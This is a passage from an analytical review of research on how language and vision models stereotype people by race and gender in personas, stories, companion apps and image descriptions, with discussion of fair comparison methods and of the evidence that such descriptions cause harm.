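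*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) treats equal treatment and awareness of difference as complements, each suited to different questions. In descriptions of people, the physical features can vary by group while figurative language stays equally common. A model can describe a Black woman's hair as coily and a White woman's as straight, as long as it compares each to a halo about equally often.

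### What users of AI companions consider a stereotype

In September 2023 Meta launched a set of AI-run profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One of them, Liv, described herself as a "proud Black queer momma of two" and wrote about Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, and her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. The profiles went viral in 2025, critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta shut the profiles down. Each detail of Liv's life fits some real woman, but the profile combined too many of the expected ones.

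Claire and colleagues audited race-coded AI companions by giving submissiveness and aggression questionnaires to 300 personas that varied in race, gender, income and age. Three models completed both questionnaires three times for each persona, for a total of 5,400. The models' results were consistent on Asian submissiveness but not on aggression. Ministral-14B's aggression scores were 21.3 points higher for Black men and 24.6 points higher for Hispanic men than for White men. The gaps were 7.7 and 9.5 points for Qwen 3.5-9B, and GPT-5-nano showed no reliable gap for either group.

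The averages show where Ministral's large gaps came from. They cover both genders, and all ages and incomes.

| Personas | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Black | 100.5 | 97.1 | 103.2 |
| Indigenous | 103.3 | 108.2 | 106.9 |

The models give roughly similar results for Black and Indigenous personas. Ministral differs mainly in making White personas unusually calm. Answers to question 1 should therefore report each group's level as well as the gap, because a gap can come from how a model describes the default group.

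The researchers then interviewed 12 people who used AI companions: five Asian, four Black, one Black and White, one White and one Hispanic. Each chose a race and gender for a companion and talked to two versions of it, both running on GPT-5-nano. The researchers instructed one version to enact its race and bring it up naturally, and told the other that its character had no race. Participants didn't know which was which.

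Participants disagreed about whether the companions were stereotyped and whether a companion's race should affect how it behaves. The first version produced lines such as "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries." One participant called such lines forced, another found the same version accurate, and a third noticed little stereotyping. Some thought companions shouldn't stereotype at all. Others expected a Black or Asian companion to differ from a generic one, perhaps in its favourite foods or sports, and were disappointed when it didn't. One Black man said that stereotypes have no place in AI, but also complained that his Black companion was too meek, because Black people "always want to defend themselves".

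Twelve people are too few to show how common any of these opinions is, and the setting probably made the opinions stronger. In pilot sessions participants role-played ordinary scenes, such as meeting at a party, and race hardly mattered. The researchers then switched to opening questions adapted from the questionnaires, including one about using violence to protect one's rights. The conversations were also about behaviour, not looks. But the interviews show that belonging to a group doesn't determine what a person considers a stereotype of it, so a tester can't resolve a coding dispute by asking one Black coder about Black personas and one Asian coder about Asian ones.

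Nearly everyone preferred the second version, and some thought it was better at playing the race they had chosen, although its instructions assigned it no race. They had picked a race on the setup page and then perceived it in the replies. Coders who know a persona's race could easily read it into the text in the same way. Hiding the label won't always prevent this, because a phrase like "generations of strong Black women" reveals the race.

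## Comparing models, languages and human writers

It is hard to tell from published figures whether one model describes people better than another model or a human writer would, because the studies usually differ in more than one way.

### What a fair comparison requires

Two models' descriptions are comparable if the tester gave both models identical prompts, collected the same number of texts for each group, requested the same length, reported refusals and compared groups against the same default group. Changing the default group alone can change which words are listed as distinctive. Suppose two models both use "petite" often for Asian and Latina women and rarely for White women. The word will be listed for Asian women if one tester compares the first model's descriptions of them with its descriptions of White women, but may be missing if another tester compares the second model's descriptions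 of Asian women with those of all other women combined, even though the models behave identically.

Length is easier to overlook. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model writes 50-word personas and another writes 200-word personas. Each writes 100 Asian and 100 White personas, and both use three descriptors at the same rates.

| Word | Uses per 1,000 words (Asian / White) | z-score, terse model | z-score, wordy model |
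|---|---|---|---|
| petite | 4.0 / 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| silky | 2.4 / 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| golden | 3.2 / 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

These z-scores come from the Marked Words formula, with a prior of 1,000 words that contains each descriptor twice. Only "petite" passes the cutoff of 1.96 for the terse model, but all three words pass for the wordy one. This difference arises only because the wordy model produced four times as much text.

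*VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) had six models describe the same photographs. GPT-4V's descriptions averaged 784 characters, while those of Midjourney, an image generator that can also describe pictures, averaged 180.

If one model writes 200-word personas and another writes 50-word ones, keeping a random 25 of the first model's 100 personas for each group gives both models 5,000 words per group. This makes their statistics comparable, but someone who reads one of the longer personas still sees more descriptors. The share of personas that contain each word captures this difference.

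Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, met most of these conditions. They had 16 models write bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, varying only the storyteller's role, the family's country of origin and whether the child was a daughter or a son. They requested a new version when a story was much too short or too long, and excluded 4,327 of 67,200 outputs as refusals or failures. They counted words per 1,000 tokens. They left Llama 3.2 1B out of their overall comparisons because it produced so few usable stories.

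The study is about gender and character, not race and looks, but it shows how misleading a raw count can be. In stories for daughters, words for acting and deciding ranged from 17 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-OSS 20B to 46 for Gemma 3 12B. This gap reflects general vocabulary and doesn't show how either model treats girls. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore compared each model's stories for daughters with its stories for sons. In all 15 remaining models, the balance shifted from warmth towards action when the child was a son, although the shift for Mistral 7B was too small to be sure of.

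Models also produced similar gaps in different ways. In sons' stories, GPT-4.1 used fewer words for warmth and about as many for action, while Gemma 3 12B used more words for action and about as many for warmth. As with the race-coded AI companions, a gap is hard to interpret without the level for each group.

### People and models answering the same questions

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, compared generated personas with people's descriptions of themselves. They recruited 141 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person answered six questions, one asking for a self-description and the others about aspirations, defining traits, an average day, core values and skills. After removing 15 people whose answers a detector flagged as AI-written, the researchers had 756 answers from 126 people, with 21 to 28 people in each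 of the five main racial groups.

They then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 the same six questions, collecting the last responses in May 2025. Each model answered as someone with a participant's demographic details. One version of the prompt stated only race, a second added age, a third added gender, and a fourth added occupation, nationality and relationship status. With 126 participants, three models and four versions, this produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

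The researchers found the marked words in each set of answers, with White as the default, and scored the answers for sentiment. They also used four formulas for storytelling:

- diversity, or how much the texts within a group differ from one another
- novelty, or how far a group's diversity departs from that of all the texts together
- surprisal, or how much each sentence differs from the one before
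- complexity, or how rare and varied the vocabulary is

The table gives some of the marked words, from all versions of the prompt, and the diversity scores for the race-only version.

| Group | Words in generated answers | Words in people's answers | Diversity, models | Diversity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, uplift, jazz | skills, analytical, career, friendly | 1.388 | 1.878 |
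| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival | 1.101 | 1.905 |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | science, god, design, freedom | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| White | midwest, hiking, honesty, town | husband, home, southern, children | 1.684 | 1.917 |

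The models wrote mainly about ancestry, food, music and hardship when they answered as members of marked groups. People in those groups wrote more about work, study and hobbies. The Asian participants' list included "math" and "anime", which would look like stereotypes if a model had produced them. But there were only 26 Asian participants, so one or two participants with that interest could have put either word on the list.

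Generated answers were also more positive than people's for every group. A neural sentiment classifier gave answers generated for Hispanic personas an average score of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for answers from Hispanic participants. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the overall pattern *algorithmic othering*, meaning that models make people from minorities highly visible as members of their group but less believable as individuals.

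The models' prompts named a race, whereas the survey's introduction told people only that it was about how individuals express their identities. People had less reason to bring up race, so some of the difference between their answers and the models' comes from the instructions. Giving the model more detail about the person didn't solve the problem, however. In an earlier version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2025) give an example of a model answering as an African American woman with a full profile, including her job as an engineer. She names resilience as a defining trait and recalls often being the only woman and person of colour in the room. A participant whose answer appears beside the model's wrote about raising five children, volunteering as a patient advocate and spending too much time in doctors' offices.

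The race-only prompts also biased the comparison with people against the models. Every Asian persona came from the same short prompt, while the Asian participants differed in age, job and other ways, so the participants' answers were bound to vary more. This can't explain the differences between groups of personas, because the White personas also came from identical prompts and were much more varied. Fuller prompts didn't close the gap with people either. Overall diversity rose from 1.621 with race alone to 1.713 with a full profile, compared with 1.910 for the human answers.

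The exact scores are less reliable than their order. The researchers' diversity formula can't produce an average much above 1 for groups of this size, so the published figures must use another scale. Novelty isn't evidence independent of diversity. It ranks the groups in exactly the reverse order, because a group whose personas are unusually alike departs furthest from the average. The texts may also have differed in length. The researchers asked people for at least 500 words per question, or 3,000 words in total, in a survey lasting up to 30 minutes, and hardly anyone can write that much in that time.

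None of the top ten marked words for any group describes skin, hair, eyes or build, except perhaps "black" in some uses. This is weak evidence that these models had stopped exoticising bodies, because only one of the six questions invited a physical description. Even so, one sample persona begins "When I look in the mirror, I see the spirit of my ancestors" and doesn't describe the face.

A better human baseline for descriptors would come from people who, like the models, were asked to write as someone of a stated race. Cheng and colleagues compared such texts with the models' in 2023, but they used a stereotype lexicon that missed most of the relevant content. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a better measure.

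### Stories from 23 models in ten languages

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model invented the rest. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages besides English, and every model wrote 2,844 stories in each language.

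Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's profile on 19 attributes. The researchers counted a fixed attribute and an invented one as associated if the link was statistically significant and the invented attribute was at least twice as common with the fixed one as it was overall. For example, 12 of the 23 models gave Jewish characters jobs in finance at least twice as often as they did characters overall. The researchers found 1,580 distinct associations.

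The researchers asked 247 people in the UK to judge which associations were harmful, to avoid deciding this themselves. About eight people rated each association on a five-point scale, and a median of 4 or more counted as harmful. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. A quarter of these associations appeared in at least half of the models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the differences between developers were not statistically conclusive.

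A range of 20 to 45 across 23 models is not a strong reason to prefer one model to another. If all the models were equally biased and their counts varied at random around 33, the highest and lowest would typically be about 22 apart, close to the observed gap of 25. This is only a rough guide, because harmful associations aren't independent random events, but it suggests that the models at the two ends of the ranking could easily change places if the test were repeated.

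The results for language are more useful to a tester. When a model produced a harmful association, it did so in only one or two languages about half the time. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. They linked living in the countryside with illiteracy almost only in languages they associated with developing countries. Associations also overlapped more among French, Italian and Dutch than among most other languages, although Dutch is from a different language family. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models adopt the stereotypes of the culture a language evokes, rather than just translating English ones. If descriptors vary in the same way, a translated list of English words would miss many of them, and a tester would have to build a new list from texts in each language.

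The main results of *StereoTales* cover social attributes, such as age, gender, religion, education, income, occupation and immigration status, none of which concerns skin, hair, eyes or build. The paper therefore shows that models of 2026 still stereotype when they write freely, but it doesn't show whether they still call Asian women "petite". The stories are public, so anyone could search them for physical descriptors. Each model wrote only 36 stories per fixed attribute value in each language, which is enough to study the models as a group but too few to rank them.

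The 23 models also rated the same associations. Their average ratings followed the human ones moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models judged stereotypes about education, income, age and religion less harmful than people did, and those about gender slightly more harmful. The human panel was about 90% White and may have missed harms that other groups would notice, which matters to anyone planning to have a model judge descriptors in place of people.

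### Children in bedtime stories

Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) made appearance one of the main subjects of *Biased Tales*. They collected 5,531 bedtime stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, using prompts such as "I am an asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." Two people listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o did so for the rest.

Girls received 55% more appearance attributes than boys, even though the prompts did not mention either child's looks. "Hair" was the attribute word most strongly associated with girls, whereas boys were described as "young", "adventurous" and "brave".

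Differences by ethnicity were more about culture. Stories for non-Western families focused on heritage, tradition and family, and 76% of those for Middle Eastern parents took place in a desert. But the attribute words listed for individual models include some physical ones. In one model's stories, "blue", "golden", "hair" and "beautiful" were associated with White families, "skin" and "radiant" with African American families, and "curly" with Latino families. In another model's stories, "strong" and "skin" were associated with African American families, and "eyes" and "black" with Middle Eastern families. In both lists, the words for Asian families, such as "gentle", "patient" and "respectful", describe only character.

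These associations are modest. The strongest physical one for White families, "blue", has a correlation of 0.34, and each model wrote only 45 stories per ethnicity. Even so, a model linked "beautiful" to being White when it only had to describe a fictional child for a bedtime story.

Physical traits made up 19.1% of the attributes in Llama 3 8B's stories, 12.2% in GPT-4o's and 6.5% in Mixtral's. Rooein and colleagues call the differences between models minor, but Llama's share is almost three times Mixtral's. The models received the same prompts, and longer stories don't automatically raise a share as they do a count. The share measures how much a model writes about looks in general, so a model with a high share could still treat every group alike.

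*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to eight languages and about 350,000 stories from three small open models. Its program extracted adjectives for the main character's traits, words for the setting, and cultural references, but had no separate category for appearance. The study therefore has no figure for the other seven languages that can be compared with the 55% gap between girls and boys.

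In the larger collection, Llama-3.2-1B showed almost no difference between boys' and girls' stories on most themes. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited vocabulary and generic plots rather than better training, which means that the least capable model in a comparison can appear to be the fairest.

Missing data also limits the comparison. A language detector recognised only 49% of the Swahili stories as Swahili, compared with at least 95% for each of the other languages. Among Llama-3.1-8B's Swahili stories, it recognised 31%. The researchers had to exclude the stories that failed this check, but those that remain may not be typical of what the models would write if they were fluent in Swahili. Differences between the Swahili and English stories could therefore reflect fluency as much as culture.

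### Stories and descriptions written from photographs

With photographs, researchers can vary a person's looks without naming a race. They have done this mainly to study *homogeneity bias*, the tendency to describe members of one group as more alike than members of another. In a 2024 study using written prompts, Messi Lee and two colleagues reported that ChatGPT wrote more uniform texts about racial and ethnic minorities than about White Americans, and about women than about men. Later studies gave vision-language models images of faces.

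Lee and Jeon (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, used pairs of computer-generated faces. Each pair showed the same fictional person, but one face had features that people had rated as more typically Black. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.2-11B each wrote 50 stories of about 50 words for every face. A program converted each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Two of GPT-4o mini's stories about a woman called Maya, who starts a community garden in "a bustling city", had a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1.

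All three models wrote more uniform stories for the more typically Black faces. The differences were small, between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations. In GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2, they were larger for women than for men. The tiny reported p-values overstate the certainty, because the program compared every story with many others and there were only ten pairs of faces for each gender.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, got a different result with photographs of 40 real people, half Black and half White. Their prompt asked for a story about "this American person's typical day". GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3.2 and BLIP-3 wrote more uniform stories about White people than about Black people, and a fourth model, Ovis1.6, showed no difference. More typical racial features didn't make the stories more uniform in any model, and made them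 slightly less uniform in Llama-3.2.

Both experiments tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.2, so the change in the effect of racial features must come from the faces, the prompt or chance. The altered faces are better for isolating particular features, while the photographs are closer to what users upload. Neither design is clearly the right one, so it would be unwise to say that these models describe Black people, or White people, as more alike. The finding about gender was more consistent. All five models in the two experiments wrote more uniform stories about women than about men, although the 2024 experiment included only Black faces.

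The 2025 experiment also sorted the stories by topic, including appearance. BLIP-3 wrote about appearance more for Black people than for White people, while the other three models showed no reliable racial difference. All four mentioned basketball more often for Black people.

Descriptions of photographs contain more physical detail than such short stories do. Huang and colleagues used Google Images to find 700 pictures of women and men from five racial groups in seven occupations. Six models described each picture 16 times, and the researchers listed ten marked words for each group. The table shows the words on three of the models' lists that refer to physical features or headscarves.

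| Group in the photograph | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaMA-3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | none | none | none |
| Black | bald, braids, braided | curly | skin, braids, curly, bald |
| Hispanic | none | none | none, unless "dark" refers to hair or skin |
| Middle Eastern | hijab, headscarf, beard | hijab | hijab, headscarf |
| White | none | blond, eyes | ponytail |

When the six models describe pictures of Asian people, the words that stand out are "laptop", "desk" and "statue". None of the models' lists of standout words includes "petite" or "almond-shaped", which models often use to describe an imagined Asian woman. The lists are short, however, and cover men as well as women, so these two words may still have appeared in some descriptions.

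Many words on the lists reflect what the pictures showed. "Hijab" appears for all six models, partly because of the photographs that a search for Middle Eastern women returns. "Embiid" and "nowitzki" appear because Gemini named two well-known basketball players. To attribute a word such as "hijab" or "braids" to the model, a tester needs to know how many of the pictures show one. Racial labels are less open to this objection, because White faces were as visible as Asian ones, yet the models labelled them much less often. "Asian" is on four of the six lists for Asian people, while "white" is on none of the lists for White people.

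### Which differences between models hold up

Models differ in how much they write about bodies, as the gap between Llama 3 8B and Mixtral shows. Two open models, LLaMA-3.2 Vision and LLaVA-v1.6, also differed when describing photographs. LLaMA's list for Black people has at least four words for physical features, and LLaVA's has none. Length can't explain this difference, because their descriptions averaged almost the same length, 319 and 334 characters. Both models worked from the same pictures, so the difference lies in which details each one mentioned.

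It is much less certain which models treat groups most unequally. The 2025 ranking by Lutz and colleagues partly measured repetition and insensitivity to race. The racial difference in uniformity reversed when the test changed, and the counts in *StereoTales* don't cover physical appearance. No published study seems to have compared the leading models of late 2026 on physical descriptors under matched conditions, so there is little evidence that one of them is fairer than another in this respect.

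Anyone choosing between two models will have to test both for appearance stereotypes. The same model should stereotype less whether the prompts use group labels or surnames, and whether they ask for self-descriptions or stories. If a different prompt reverses the ranking, the result depends on the prompt and is not a sound basis for choosing a model.

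## What harm the descriptions do and how strong the evidence is

The word lists show what models write, but not whether it harms anyone. The argument that the descriptions cause harm has five steps. The table grades each step, assuming that the earlier steps it depends on are true. "Shown" means researchers have observed the step itself, "plausible" means they have observed something close to it, and "untested" means the closest studies measured something else.

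| Step | Grade | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Models produce the descriptions in ordinary use | plausible | Researchers wrote nearly all the prompts |
| People read them | shown | The number of readers is unknown |
| The descriptions demean or distress the people described | plausible | Most of the evidence concerns remarks made by people |
| Other readers' beliefs shift | plausible | The experiments used bare statements, not descriptions |
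| Decisions about real people change | untested | The closest studies tested how models judge faces |

Some parts of the argument that these descriptions cause harm could be true even if others are false. For example, a description could distress an Asian woman who reads it without changing anyone else's beliefs or decisions.

### Ordinary use and its readers

Everyday chatbot requests, such as for a character in a novel or a draft of a dating profile, may produce phrases like "almond-shaped eyes" less often than requests for a detailed self-description do. The stories that Cheng and colleagues generated had no distinctive appearance words, but the bedtime stories in *Biased Tales*, whose prompts imitated a parent's request, emphasized girls' looks.

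*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five popular companion apps already on sale (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) as they stood in November 2025. A researcher followed a script through each app as a new user, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription, and the team annotated recordings of the sessions.

Of the 17 stereotyped portrayals of characters found, eight were in Paradot and six were in Linky. Linky described one skin colour as "yellow", apparently meaning Asian skin. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others, and it offered few or no body types outside conventional standards of beauty.

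These faults are in menus and prices, so a better language model wouldn't fix them. They still matter because a customer who sees white skin at a higher price can easily take it for the premium option. But the counts are small, and the researchers sent the characters only a few messages, so the review can't show how often a companion's own messages mention skin or eyes.

Rauh and colleagues cite figures of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users and a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 72% had used an AI companion at least once. If one ChatGPT user in 10,000 asked for a description of a person in a given week, that would produce more than 80,000 descriptions, each usually read by at least the person who asked for it. The true share of users who ask is unknown, as is the share of those requests that mention race.

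### Why a compliment can hurt

Most of the evidence that favourable stereotypes hurt people comes from psychology, and much of it predates chatbots. Psychologists commonly define prejudice as a negative evaluation of a person or group. Siy and Cheryan (2016) point out that a stereotype worded as praise seems to fall outside that definition. Social pressure has made people less willing to voice negative stereotypes but has largely not affected positive ones.

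In an experiment published in 2013, the psychologists Siy and Cheryan paired each Asian American participant with a White partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner took one of two tasks and gave the participant the other, which required maths. The partner explained to half the participants that "all Asians are good at math". Those participants reported more anger and annoyance than the others, and feeling reduced to their race helped explain the difference. The researchers found a similar pattern with other compliments, including that Asians are hardworking and that women are nurturing.

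Some people don't mind favourable stereotypes about their group. In a 1997 study of Asian American students, Oyserman and Sakamoto found that 52% reacted negatively to their group's reputation as a "model minority", while 26% reacted positively. Women who accept flattering generalisations about women tend to report greater well-being. Subtle reminders of a favourable stereotype have sometimes improved people's performance, but Cheryan and Bodenhausen found in 2000 that Asian American women did worse on a maths test after a reminder of their race.

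The harm may also depend on culture. The University of Washington's *negative effects of positive stereotypes*, a summary of this research, notes that positive stereotypes can be more harmful in American contexts than in Asian ones, so American findings may not hold in Asia.

The usual compliment for Black women is strength, which is prominent in the 2025 word lists. The Strong Black Woman ideal holds that Black women should endure hardship without complaint while caring for everyone else. Donovan and West (2015) surveyed 92 Black college women and found that stress was more closely linked to depressive symptoms among those who endorsed the ideal moderately or strongly than among those who endorsed it little. They found no such difference for anxiety.

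A survey like this can't show that the "strong Black woman" ideal causes distress. It also measured how strongly the women themselves held the ideal, not how often they encountered it in other people's words. Applying the finding to AI would require showing that reading about "generations of strong Black women" makes the ideal harder to escape.

None of this research measured exposure to AI text. In the maths experiment, a person made the remark to the participant in person and acted on it. A generated persona describes an invented woman and is addressed to nobody in particular. Readers of her race could feel reduced to it in the same way, but they may find a paragraph on a screen easier to ignore.

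### Being called exotic

Research on the word "exotic" is more relevant to physical descriptors because it concerns looks. *You're So Exotic Looking* (Azhar, Alvarez and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,156 tweets posted between October 2016 and December 2017 under the hashtag #thisis2016. Four members of the team, all Asian American women and social workers, sorted the tweets into themes. The tweets describe other people treating Asian American and Pacific Islander women as exotic, openly sexualising them and expecting them to be passive, while seeing the men as weak and asexual.

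In *Boss Called Me His China Doll*, a conference paper on the same data, Farina, Azhar and colleagues (2021) kept the tweets that seemed to answer a journalist's call for Asian Americans to share racist encounters. Because the tweets aren't a random sample, they can show what form such encounters take but not how common they are.

*Intersectional discrimination and its impact on Asian American women's mental health*, a review of earlier research, found reports of exoticising or fetishising treatment in 11 of 15 qualitative studies. Women described comments on their "doll-like or child-like" appearance and "porcelain-like features", which resemble the words "delicate" and "smooth" in GPT-4's personas. In *Navigating silence*, a study of Asian women at the University of California, a Vietnamese student in her early thirties said some people had admitted to loving Asian women because she always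 looked like a teenager.

The philosopher Robin Zheng examined the ethics of this kind of attention in *Why Yellow Fever Isn't Flattering* (2016). "Yellow fever" is slang for a sexual preference for Asian women. Its defenders often argue that liking straight black hair and a small frame is merely a matter of taste, no more objectionable than preferring blondes to brunettes.

It is hard to prove that a preference for Asian women ("yellow fever") comes from racial stereotypes, which is the usual objection to it. Zheng instead considers how the preference affects the women it targets. An Asian woman who knows that yellow fever exists has reason to wonder whether a partner values her or would be just as happy with any other Asian woman. The preference also sets her apart from other women by race. Blondes rarely carry a comparable burden, and hair colour doesn't divide a society the way race does.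 Zheng concludes that the preference is objectionable even if it is only a matter of taste.

This reasoning can be applied to language models because it doesn't depend on motives. If "petite" has the same effect on readers, it doesn't matter whether a model "means" anything by it. But the argument does need evidence of such effects, and Zheng's example comes from relationships, where a woman has to decide whether to trust someone. A model's description of an invented woman doesn't put anyone in that position. An AI companion might indirectly put a real woman there, if a user got used to a compliant Asian girlfriend on his phone and expected the same of the next Asian woman he dated.

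Some people would say this evidence is unnecessary, because a portrayal can demean a group even if no member of the group ever reads it. On that view, the pattern in the word lists is already a harm. Others think harm requires someone to be worse off, and showing that would take studies that nobody has yet done with text. An experiment can't settle which view is right, because the disagreement is about what harm is.

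### What East Asian viewers objected to in generated images

The most direct evidence about AI output comes from images. In *Imagining the Far East*, Lan, An and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people from China, nine from South Korea and seven from Japan to write their own prompts for "an attractive East Asian woman" in DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. The participants then reviewed their own images, 675 in all, and explained any bias they saw. They considered only 43.7% satisfactory.

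The researchers sorted the complaints into 18 biases and four broader patterns.

| Pattern | Reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Westernisation | 144 | heavy makeup, sharp cheekbones, high noses |
| Sexualisation and feminisation | 64 | revealing clothes, porcelain skin, slender figures |
| Overuse or misuse of cultural symbols | 63 | ancient costumes, Japanese umbrellas in a Korean scene |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | slanted eyes |

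About half the complaints were that the women looked too Western, which is almost the opposite of exoticising. The complaints about skin and body size more closely match the pattern in text. One participant tried "plump", "fat", "chubby" and even "80kg", and the model still drew slim women. Another participant noted that the women all had long, straight black hair.

An older model had already produced sexualised images of women of some nationalities. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate front-facing photos of women from 27 countries. A program estimated the probability that each image was sexually explicit. The average probability was 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women, although the prompts differed only in the country.

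Lan and colleagues' study shows that East Asian viewers notice and dislike some of these portrayals. It didn't measure distress, and the number of complaints is not a count of harms. The interviewers asked about bias, which probably prompted some of the complaints. Some may also reflect the participants' own prejudices, such as the objections that one woman looked Thai and that another's skin was very dark. The participants' own ideals included fair skin and a gentle manner, which an American coder might mark as stereotypes.

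The evidence on text is less direct. Claire and colleagues interviewed 12 companion users, who disagreed about what was a stereotype. The British panel for *StereoTales* rated how harmful associations seemed but did not assess whether reading them had hurt anyone.

### What reading a stereotype does to other people's beliefs

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the truth effect. One explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. In *True and Moral by Repetition* (2024), Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues tested whether the effect applies to positive stereotypes. They asked ChatGPT for a list of well-known ones and selected 40, such as "Women are nurturing" and "Italians are family-oriented".

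Participants recruited online in the United States each saw a random 20 of the 40 statements, for two seconds apiece, and then rated all 40. In the first experiment, 60 people rated how true the statements were. In the second, 90 people rated how true they were, and another 90 rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group.

| Rating | Seen before | New |
|---|---|---|
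| Truth, from 1 to 6 | 4.14 | 3.93 |
| Truth, from 0 to 100 | 65.6 | 63.2 |
| Moral wrongness, from 0 to 100 | 42.1 | 44.2 |

Reading a stereotype once made it seem slightly truer and slightly less wrong to use. All three differences were statistically significant. The statements seemed truer even in the second experiment, where the researchers had told people that they were stereotypes.

These experiments come close to testing AI text because a chatbot supplied the statements. However, the effects are small, and the researchers measured them within minutes. Earlier research found that each further repetition adds less, so multiplying two points by the number of personas someone reads would overstate the total effect.

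The format also differs, because a persona describes one petite Asian woman rather than stating that Asian women are petite. Readers would have to generalise from several such descriptions. Some might do this without noticing, while others might recognise a cliché and discount it, as critics of Meta's Liv did.

Flattering stereotypes may get less scrutiny than insulting ones. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) showed people similarly credible news articles that appeared to confirm racial differences in athletic ability, intelligence or aggressiveness. The articles about athletic ability drew less scepticism and less negative feeling than the others. A reader who would object to a model calling Black men aggressive may therefore accept "a strong, athletic build" without question.

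### Decisions about real people

The last step requires someone to read generated descriptions and then treat a real person differently. A manager might, for example, offer less help to a Black colleague because she seems strong enough to cope. This is conceivable, because Kay and colleagues list earlier research on people which found that positive stereotypes can steer members of a group into particular careers and expose them to unfairly high expectations. But none of the experiments above measured readers' decisions, and a shift of two points on a 100-point scale might not change them.

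Several 2026 studies tested how models judge people's looks, which is a separate fault from describing people in stereotypes. Any harm from a description depends on how people react to the text, but a model's judgment can itself be the decision, even if nobody reads a description. A model could describe everyone plainly and still choose job applicants by their faces, or write about Asian women's golden skin and still rank applicants fairly. Fixing one fault may not fix the other, so each needs to be tested separately.

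In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed four models pairs of computer-generated faces. Each pair showed the same face, altered so that one version looked more competent to people. Such impressions have little or no basis in reality. The models had to say which person was more competent or, in half the trials, less competent. In a second test, they had to choose a university president, a startup to invest in and a manager for a retirement portfolio. The table shows how often each model made the choice that people's impressions would predict. Random choices would give 50%.

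| Model | Competence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

Given two faces that differed in apparent trustworthiness, GPT-4o also chose the less trustworthy-looking person as the more likely serial killer, human trafficker or fraudster 68.7% of the time.

All three newer models relied on faces more than GPT-4o did when making decisions. The faces differed in apparent competence or trustworthiness, not race, so the results don't show racial discrimination. The models were also given only a face, whereas a real application would include a work history.

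*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* includes race among the features it tests. The researchers used an image generator with sliders for features such as glasses, smiling and an "East Asian" appearance. At each turn, a program changed one slider, and a model chose whether the old or new face better fit a word such as "attractive". The chosen face became the starting point for the next turn. After thousands of turns, the typical position of each slider showed which features the model linked to the word, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

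The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL 235B and Gemini 3 Flash. All four ended below 0.5 on the "East Asian" slider for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", and Gemini was at 0.16 for "attractive". Three of the four were well above 0.5 for "youthful". The clearest pattern for "criminal" was that all four models were below 0.5 on the "Feminine" slider.

The low scores for "attractive" contrast with the written personas that praise Asian women's eyes and skin. Flattering descriptions evidently do not guarantee favourable judgements. However, a program labelled the sliders, and the results partly reflect how the image generator draws an "East Asian" face. The researchers also leave open whether these preferences affect real decisions.

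Li and colleagues looked for bias in how small open models represent emoji internally, as lists of numbers. They compared emoji of people in 82 roles, in different skin tones, with sets of "good" and "bad" emoji. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2-1.5B, lighter-skinned figures were closer to the good set, while in Mistral-7B they were closer to the bad one. The results for Llama and Mistral reversed in a second test, which replaced the good and bad emoji with words for positive or negative concepts. Darker-skinned figures were then closer to the positive words in Llama, and lighter-skinned figures were closer to them in Mistral.

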